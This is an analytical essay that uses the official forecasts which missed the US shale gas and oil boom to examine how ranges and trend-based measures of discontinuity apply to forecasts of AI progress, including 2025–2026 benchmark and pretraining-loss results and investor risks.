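P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

A forecast that includes reasons sounds more convincing, but it can't be more likely than the same forecast without them. "The United States will import a lot of LNG in 2025" is at least as likely as the same statement with "because Canadian fields decline and regulators approve terminals faster" added. Morgan adds that a scenario is a single path through countless possible futures, so its exact probability is zero. Only a range of futures can have a useful probability.

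Experiments on how scenarios affect forecasts have had mixed results. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research in the field, describes a 2013 study by Önkal and colleagues in which participants received a model's forecast, some of them with an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one or both. Optimistic scenarios led people to adjust the forecast more. Scenarios also made people's ranges more symmetric. In a later experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, scenarios made forecasts less accurate and led to worse production decisions.

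Morgan and Keith's argument applies better to the National Petroleum Council than to EIA. The Council's two detailed scenarios gave almost the same figure for gas production in 2025, while EIA's side cases had little storyline. EIA analysts may still have found decline easier to imagine than growth, since most of their data came from ageing fields, but there is no direct evidence of how they thought.

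One set of storylines did include abundance. In the early 2000s, the Pew Center, an American climate policy organisation, held two workshops with companies and independent experts. The resulting report, *U.S. Energy Scenarios for the 21st Century*, describes three futures, including "Awash in Oil and Gas", in which both fuels are cheap, abundant and reliably available. The participants used this scenario to study carbon emissions and did not say how likely it was. Even so, it was closer to the American gas market of the 2010s than any case in AEO2005, so storylines do not always narrow people's view of the future.

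Morgan recommends bounding analysis, in which the forecaster lists every development that could make a quantity high or low, then asks critics to find what is missing. In 2004, a list of reasons for high gas production could easily have included horizontal wells in other shales, since 25 more companies had applied to drill such wells in the Barnett the year before. The forecaster would still have had to estimate how much gas those wells could add, and this was where EIA's estimates went wrong.

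### The defence that projections are conditional

EIA replies to such criticism that it does not make long-term predictions. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey's foreword to AEO2026 describes the Outlook as a set of products for "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions". The Reference case's new name, the Counterfactual Baseline, reflects the same view. EIA compares the case to an experimental control. To estimate the effect of a new law, analysts run the model with and without the law and compare the results. If both runs put gas production 5 Tcf too low, the error may cancel out.

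A baseline works as a control for estimating a law's effect only if the law would have about the same effect with or without the gas the baseline missed. Suppose Congress had asked in 2005 how much gas prices in 2025 would fall if it sped up permits for LNG import terminals. With the projected 6.4 Tcf of LNG imports, the effect could have been large. But in 2025 the United States was actually exporting LNG, so the law would have done almost nothing. A baseline this far wrong is a poor control, even if nobody regards it as a prediction.

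The defence is stronger for other errors. EIA assumes that tax credits expire on the dates set in law. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar power several times, and EIA gives this as one reason it underestimated both. AEO2005 made its projections conditional on known technology as well as current law. But Devon had published results from horizontal shale wells more than a year before EIA released AEO2005, so the technology condition excuses little of the error on shale.

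Critics also point out that people plan with these projections despite the disclaimers. Paltsev (2021), an energy researcher at MIT, describes energy scenarios as useful tools for policy, planning and investment decisions. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making found that many users drop the cautionary language and treat the numbers as predictions, especially when they come from EIA or the International Energy Agency. It suggests several reasons why forecasters still publish single-line projections, including a fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look less expert and a belief that users cannot cope with it. The Center rejects that belief because the public already understands the widening cone on hurricane maps.

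*A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) argues that scenarios influence investment whether or not they are accurate. Governments and companies that rely on the same respected projections make consistent plans, and can avoid some of the blame if the plans fail. The International Energy Agency, for example, kept raising its projections of new solar capacity but still underestimated it year after year. Higher projections might have attracted more investment and led to more solar power.

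Low projections of shale gas don't seem to have held back shale drilling in the same way, because gas producers had results from their own wells. The projections mattered more to power companies and LNG terminal developers, who had to rely on other people's estimates of supply.

EIA broke no promise, because its wording was conditional, but that does not make the ranges more useful to a planner, who needs to know what could happen and roughly how likely it is. The new name does not help either, because EIA gives no probability for any of the eleven cases in AEO2026.

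### Who expected abundance

Most of the people who were early to expect plentiful gas, and expected it for the right reason, worked for companies with good wells. Devon bought Mitchell Energy in 2002, and Mark Papa later moved EOG Resources into oil because he expected a glut of gas.

Others came close for different reasons. In AEO2001, EIA projected 29 Tcf for 2020, but the projection relied on other kinds of gas. A study published by INGAA, the association of interstate gas pipeline companies, had a separate "upside" case for unconventional gas. Terry Engelder's estimate of 489 Tcf for the Marcellus came in 2009, when the boom was already under way.

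Claims to have foreseen the boom should be treated with some caution. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making cites research on hindsight bias showing that people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Purchases and leases are better evidence of what someone believed than later recollections. The purchases by Devon and EOG show that both companies expected a great deal from shale, but not that they expected US gas production to double.

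In 2004, a shale boom depended on three things. The Barnett method had to work in other shales, costs had to keep falling, and companies had to keep drilling when their own success pushed prices down. Suppose a forecaster gave the first a 40% chance, and each of the others a 40% chance if the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all three would be 0.4³, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a boom could be unlikely and still belong in a forecaster's range. At the high end, a 90% range leaves out only the top 5% of outcomes, so it would have just reached the boom.

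By late 2006, companies were producing gas from the Fayetteville and other shales as well as the Barnett. If the forecaster now regarded the first condition as met, the chance would rise to 16%. A careful forecaster could therefore have foreseen the boom as a possibility in 2004, though not as the most likely outcome, and should have included it by 2006. EIA had much less excuse for underestimating tight oil in AEO2012.

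### Expected breakthroughs that failed

Forecasters who had taken every promising energy source seriously would have been wrong much of the time. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the US government expected the country to make large amounts of synthetic fuel from coal and oil shale, a rock that must be heated to yield oil. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, with a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Oil prices then fell. Exxon abandoned its large Colony oil shale project in Colorado in 1982, and Congress closed the corporation in 1986, after it had financed only a few projects.

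Interest returned when oil prices rose again. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006* (2006) discussed technologies "on the cusp of being introduced" and others that made liquid fuels from unconventional sources. The Pew Center's workshops also identified hydrogen fuel cells and carbon capture as technologies with large potential benefits. Neither has changed the US energy system nearly as much as shale has. AEO2005 projected that most new gas would come from an Alaska pipeline and growing LNG imports, but the pipeline was not built and the growth in imports did not happen.

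Shale gas failed in Poland. In 2011 a study for EIA estimated that the country had 187 Tcf of technically recoverable shale gas, enough for centuries at its rate of consumption. Exxon, Chevron and other companies leased land, and Polish politicians hoped to replace Russian gas. A year later, the Polish Geological Institute put the most likely figure at 12 to 27 Tcf. Companies drilled about 70 wells, but the rock was less productive than they had hoped and the wells were expensive. Exxon left in 2012, and Chevron and ConocoPhillips left in 2015, all without producing gas commercially.

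The Polish estimate was not obviously worse than the early ones for the Marcellus. In 2011, analysts estimated both partly by comparison with other shales, because they had too few results from local wells. Anyone who had concluded from the American boom that official shale gas projections were always too low would have been badly wrong about Poland.

By 2003 companies were selling large amounts of gas from the Barnett at market prices, and competitors were paying to copy them. By contrast, synthetic fuels depended on government support and on oil staying expensive, and Poland never had a profitable well. A test of commercial production would have ruled out both failures and identified shale gas as a serious possibility several years before it had much effect on national production, though it could not have shown how large the boom would become.

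### What wider ranges would have cost planners

AEO2005 projected US net gas imports of 8.7 Tcf in 2025, but the country had net exports of 5.7 Tcf. At EIA's projected price, the 14.4 Tcf difference was worth about $69 billion a year in 2003 dollars. Many planners would have been unsure how to use a range wide enough to include both figures.

For some decisions, it would have made little difference. Suppose an LNG import terminal costs $1 billion. It is worth $2.5 billion if the country needs the gas and $0.3 billion if it does not. The developer breaks even when

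2.5*p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 1,

where *p* is the chance that the country needs the gas. The solution is about 32%. A developer who learned that there was a 10% chance of a domestic glut, and so a 90% chance that the terminal would be useful, should still have built it.

The wider range would have been more useful for smaller choices. To use invented figures again, an extra $50 million for land and design might save $1 billion in a later conversion to exports. That would be worth spending even if the chance of a glut were only 10%, because the expected saving would be $100 million. A power company could also have paid a little more for plants that burn either gas or oil. Such precautions usually cost little compared with the projects they protect.

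Wider ranges would have done harm if planners had used them as a reason to wait. In AEO2005's restricted supply case, where new sources of gas failed to arrive, gas cost $1.50 more per thousand cubic feet in 2025 than in the Reference case. On consumption of 24.5 Tcf, that comes to about $37 billion a year. Developers who stopped building terminals in the hope of a shale boom would have risked a cost of about that size.

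A high case can also encourage people to spend too much. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the rush to lease land in Poland both followed from treating a possible breakthrough as a likely one. A range with probabilities would have given planners some protection against this. EIA's high cases don't include probabilities, so readers have to guess how much money to risk on them.

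## What the case says about sudden change in AI

Comparisons between shale and AI often treat an outcome outside forecasters' ranges as the same thing as a discontinuity. A discontinuity is a sudden jump above a past trend, so it is measured against earlier data, whereas a range is what forecasters published. An outcome can therefore fall outside every published range without a sudden jump, and forecasters can correctly predict when a jump will happen.

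### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the size of the jump is

*J* = (*x*₁ − *x*₀) / *r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀),

where *x*₀ is the last figure before the jump, *x*₁ is the new figure, *t*₀ and *t*₁ are their dates, and *r* is the earlier progress per year. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine then reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of earlier progress and took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

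AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything bigger large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new figure. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that produced large, robust jumps:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
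| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
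| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 12 contained at least one large, robust jump. The average chance of such a jump was about 0.1% per trend per year, or 2% over the 20 years that AEO2005 covered. The chance is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

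Steady progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly the whole way. The first plane to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the missile jump of 1957. A large discontinuity can therefore fall well inside a careful forecaster's range.

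### Shale on the same scale

US crude oil production is an awkward fit for this measure because it was falling before the boom. It declined from 2,499 million barrels in 1993 to 1,830 million in 2008, or by about 45 million a year, and then rose to 3,442 million in 2015. The formula gives

(3,442 − 1,830) / (−45) − 7 ≈ −43 years.

A negative number of years makes no sense for such a large increase. Treating the earlier trend as roughly flat doesn't help, because the answer then depends on tiny differences in the assumed growth rate. The jump would be 74 years if production had been rising by 20 million barrels a year before 2008, and 1,605 years if it had been rising by 1 million.

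The formula also treats seven years of growth as one step. Production grew by about 7% a year from 2008 to 2012 and 13% a year from 2012 to 2015. Decline turned into fast growth, but it came from thousands of wells over several years, and no part of it was as abrupt as the first telegraph message.

Such growth was enough to take production outside the forecasters' ranges. The AEO2010 Reference case implied that crude production would grow by 2% a year between 2008 and 2015, while actual growth averaged 9.4%. That difference would put production 7% above the forecast after one year, which is an ordinary forecasting error, and 63% above it after seven years.

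Shale gas is a better test, since production was already rising. It grew by 17% a year from 2000 to 2006, when it reached about 1 Tcf, and by 48% a year from 2006 to 2010. For a trend that grows by a percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

ln(1.48) / ln(1.17) ≈ 2.5.

Each year after 2006, production grew as much as it previously had in about two and a half years, a jump of a year and a half ahead of the old trend. Even if we count everything from 2006 to 2015 as a single step, production was only about eight years ahead, too little for a moderate discontinuity. Fitting a straight line to the years 2000 to 2006 instead gives a jump of 34 years by 2010, but EIA itself reports the earlier growth as a percentage.

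So by the more natural calculation, one of EIA's largest misses involved no discontinuity. Shale gas looks more like an exception, because Grace found that sharp changes in growth rate usually come with a discontinuity. Of the 38 trends, 15 had such a change, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity.

### Whether to expect a jump in AI

The case against expecting a sudden jump in AI starts from the rarity of such jumps in technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for expecting an exception in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The group finds none of them convincing but considers the question open.

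Its best argument is that people put more effort into reaching a more valuable goal. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in the value buyers get for each dollar. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. They released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause the same explosion.

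AI Impacts responds similarly to the argument that a company could copy AGI software across a huge number of computers. Companies can copy any software this way. A new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse, so copying spreads an improvement without creating a jump.

People who expect abrupt change rely most heavily on feedback. If AI can do AI research, each improvement brings the next one closer. Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes a year and every later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Then any number of doublings fits into

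1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

Real limits would eventually stop the process, but it could go very far first. Even this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one to anyone outside the laboratory.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed scenario called AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives their median estimates of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo's is about one year and Lifland's is about two.

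AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. If each doubling in the example took 10% longer than the last, because researchers had already made the easy discoveries, progress would slow despite the feedback. The disagreement is about whether AI's help with research grows faster than the problems get harder. Evidence from earlier technologies can't settle this, because none of them could carry out the research that improved them.

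Another argument is that humans came to achieve far more than other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards, so a small improvement in AI might bring a similar leap. The reply is that evolution was not selecting apes for physics or engineering, so developers who aim directly at these skills should get there by smaller steps.

Gradual growth can also surprise people. A test score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months is only 8% after a year, which most people would call slow. A year later it is 32%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a curve is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

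The shale boom directly supports this worry about gradual growth. It is also consistent with the claim that large jumps are rare, but it makes that claim much less reassuring. EIA published projections that were far too low even after years of rising shale production.

### AI forecasts against outcomes

Few forecasts of AI state a range or a probability, and most of those that do look only a few years ahead. The best early set comes from a tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

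The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. Superforecasters gave about a 9% chance that AI would score as high as it did on MATH, a set of competition problems, while experts gave 21%. For MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, superforecasters gave 7% and experts 25%. For QuALITY, a reading test, they gave 20% and 44%.

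A 90% range leaves a 5% chance above its upper end, so all three results would have been inside the superforecasters' range, two of them near the top. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have been outside their range. The superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts about 9%.

Forecasts for one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a test of simple computer use (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). They were too optimistic about a software engineering test, for which Lifland and Kokotajlo report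 a forecast of 88% and a result of 81%.

Todd has also scored himself. He joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and gave intervals as well as central estimates:

| Measure | Central forecast | Outcome | Inside his interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | No, far too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No, far too low |
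| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | On track |
| Share of work tasks with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Yes |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Yes, so far |

Task length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task. Most other forecasters expected AI to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so eight months early.

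The errors on maths were far larger. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to about 75%. For example, the scenario had a model scoring 85% on the software test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. AEO2005's results were similarly mixed, with gas consumption close to its projection and production far from it.

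The AI forecasts failed much more quickly than the energy projections. AEO2005's projection of gas production still nearly matched actual output in 2008. FrontierMath scores passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 within about four months of his making it. Someone planning around AI will find out sooner that a range is wrong, but will have less time to respond.

This record is short, and a test score can go from low to nearly perfect in a year or two without much change in what AI does for the economy. Todd also chose to score himself publicly, and forecasters who did worse may not have done so. The 2022 tournament is better evidence, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

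### Breaks in trend in 2026

The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss. Companies first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

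METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Nine months at the new rate brought a little over five years of progress at the old rate. By the measure AI Impacts uses, that is a jump of about four and a half years, which is too small to count as a moderate discontinuity. As with shale gas, the rate changed, so the gap between the old trend and actual progress will keep widening for as long as the new rate lasts. The speed-up was smaller for shale gas, which began to grow about two and a half times as fast as before.

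How long the new rate lasts depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of research took effect together, and the company had spare computing power to apply it to. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research, which fits this timing. But gw accepts that the explanation is a guess from public information.

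Someone tracking only loss would have missed the advance from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever works. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI's, but warned that loss does not reflect this stage.

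The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two broad capability indexes did not break theirs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch.

Progress on the capability measures had sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models such as o3.

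The results in mathematics come closest to a discontinuity. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a year was four.

The progress in those six months equaled more than 34 years at the average rate since 1992, a moderate discontinuity, and eight years at the rate of the best earlier year. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, as it did for crude oil. But no plausible extension of the earlier record reaches 32 problems in half a year.

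Some of the suddenness comes from how companies publish. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 problems on a single day in October. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6%.

A threshold probably explains much of the rest. AI had been improving at mathematics for years, but even its Olympiad gold medals in 2025 did not count as solving an open problem. Once the models passed the level at which professionals had got stuck, they solved many problems at around the same time, much as the transatlantic record was broken once planes could fly far enough. Shale also crossed a threshold, when the cost of a well dropped below the value of its gas, but companies then had to drill the wells one at a time.

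AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities near AGI if recent AI progress had produced a substantial one on a measure that people had already worked to improve. Open mathematical problems fit that description well. They make the base rate for technology in general a weaker guide to AI, though they do not show that AI's effects on the economy will be sudden.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

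Both booms combined existing methods. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing were decades old when Devon put them together in the Barnett, and reinforcement learning was decades old when companies applied it to large language models. The advance from GPT-4o to o3 resembles Mitchell Energy's switch from gel to water, which got more gas out of the same rock. A forecaster can look for such combinations in advance. In March 2025, Todd named four sources of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents) and expected all four to keep working through 2028, as they have so far.

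In both shale gas and AI, using the technology also helps companies develop it further. Drillers learned from each well in the Barnett Shale how to drill the next, and gas sales helped pay for more rigs. AI companies can likewise spend their revenue on computing power for their next models.

Outsiders got data on early developments in both shale and AI, but it was often late and incomplete. Texas made data on Devon's first horizontal wells public within about a year, while Pennsylvania kept the output of individual wells confidential for five years. AI companies frequently release models and test scores, but Kaplan says they rarely share figures on pretraining loss. OpenAI's trend broke in February 2026, and outsiders saw the data only in November. For pretraining loss, one of the most informative measures, forecasters' access to data is therefore more like what outsiders had in Pennsylvania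 than in Texas.

Shale and AI face quite different physical limits. A shale well loses more than half its flow in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. A trained model does not wear out, and a company can copy it at little cost. AI still needs chips, buildings and electricity, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects scarce computing power to limit its growth. Shale gas growth slowed from 48% a year to about 25% a year after 2010, as the industry became larger and gas became cheaper. AI growth could slow for similar reasons, but not because existing models produce less over time, as wells do.

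Shale production also had agreed units, barrels of oil and cubic feet of gas, and people argued only about the forecast. AI progress has no single agreed measure, so two people can look at the same year and disagree about whether anything sudden happened.

The largest difference between shale and AI is that AI can speed up its own development. Cheaper gas did not help engineers design better wells, but AI already writes code and runs experiments for the people who build it. If that help grows quickly enough, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate AI progress by more each year.

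The evidence that this has begun is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, on an index of test results. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence for this.

Another LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist, raises a good objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The obvious cause was reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year, so their later acceleration may be the same improvement arriving a year or so late. This explanation would not account for the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because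 pretraining happens before reinforcement learning. Todd also thought AI's help to researchers was probably still too small to explain the jump he was examining.

We can't use shale to estimate how strong this feedback will become, but the case does offer a modest warning about how to model it. EIA manually set the pace of drilling progress in its model, and the simulated boom could do little to change it. An AI forecast that fixes the pace of research in advance has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree.

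### The problem with choosing one famous miss

People discuss the shale boom because forecasters missed it. A case chosen for that reason will show forecasters being too cautious, whether or not they usually are. Suppose 100 technologies looked promising in 2004 and five later grew far beyond every published range. A detailed study of one of those five could explain a great deal about how ranges fail, but it would not show that the other 95 had disappointed or grown about as expected.

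The synthetic fuel programme, the Alaska gas pipeline and Polish shale gas all belong in the larger group. An official who knew only those cases would have concluded that forecasters are too optimistic about new energy sources. Someone choosing among AI forecasts can be similarly selective, by citing only the researchers who said 2054 or only the scenario whose timeline was too fast.

AI Impacts faced a milder version of the problem because it searched for trends that looked discontinuous, so it treats its results as an upper limit. A fairer test would list technologies or forecasts first and look up the outcomes afterwards. EIA's retrospectives do this for energy, because they include every edition and many variables. The 2022 tournament does it for AI on a small scale, and its results are a better reason than the shale boom to expect AI forecasts to be too low.

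### Abundance and investors' losses

The shale comparison has also become popular with investors, who are mainly interested in who lost money. In November 2025, Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* summarised two essays on it, by Jeff Currie, an analyst at the investment firm Carlyle, and Henry Gladwyn of the venture capital firm OMERS Ventures. Both essays start from the fact that shale made the United States the largest producer of oil and gas, while many of the people who financed the drilling lost heavily after 2014.

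Currie argues that technology companies now invest like energy companies. They used to need few physical assets, but AI requires data centres and power plants. They sell computing by the hour, much as a power company sells electricity, at a price that depends on supply and demand. A large supply of cheap computing from China could do to American AI companies what cheap Saudi oil did to shale producers. Gladwyn also compares China to OPEC. He writes that abundance in shale "triumphed geopolitically but starved capital of returns", and expects AI to follow the same path.

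Investors in AI could lose everything even if forecasts of AI capability prove too low. Fast progress makes AI cheaper and older equipment less valuable, which helps customers but can ruin anyone who borrowed to buy the equipment. Many shale investors were right about the technology and still lost everything.

But the comparison is weaker on demand. Axios points out that oil companies largely knew the size of their market, which grew slowly, while demand for AI has been growing exponentially. If the price of computing halves and customers buy three times as much, revenue rises by 50%. The price of oil fell by more than half between 2013 and 2015, but people did not drive three times as much. Superforecasters predicted that revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it passed $100 billion in July. However, high revenue doesn't show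 that the companies will be profitable, and shale producers also had plenty of revenue.

Currie sees another difference in the structure of the industry. People worry about a monopoly in generative AI, but nobody did in shale, where many companies drilled and none could keep the price up alone. A few dominant AI companies might keep prices high enough to recover their investment, if cheaper foreign models do not take their customers first.
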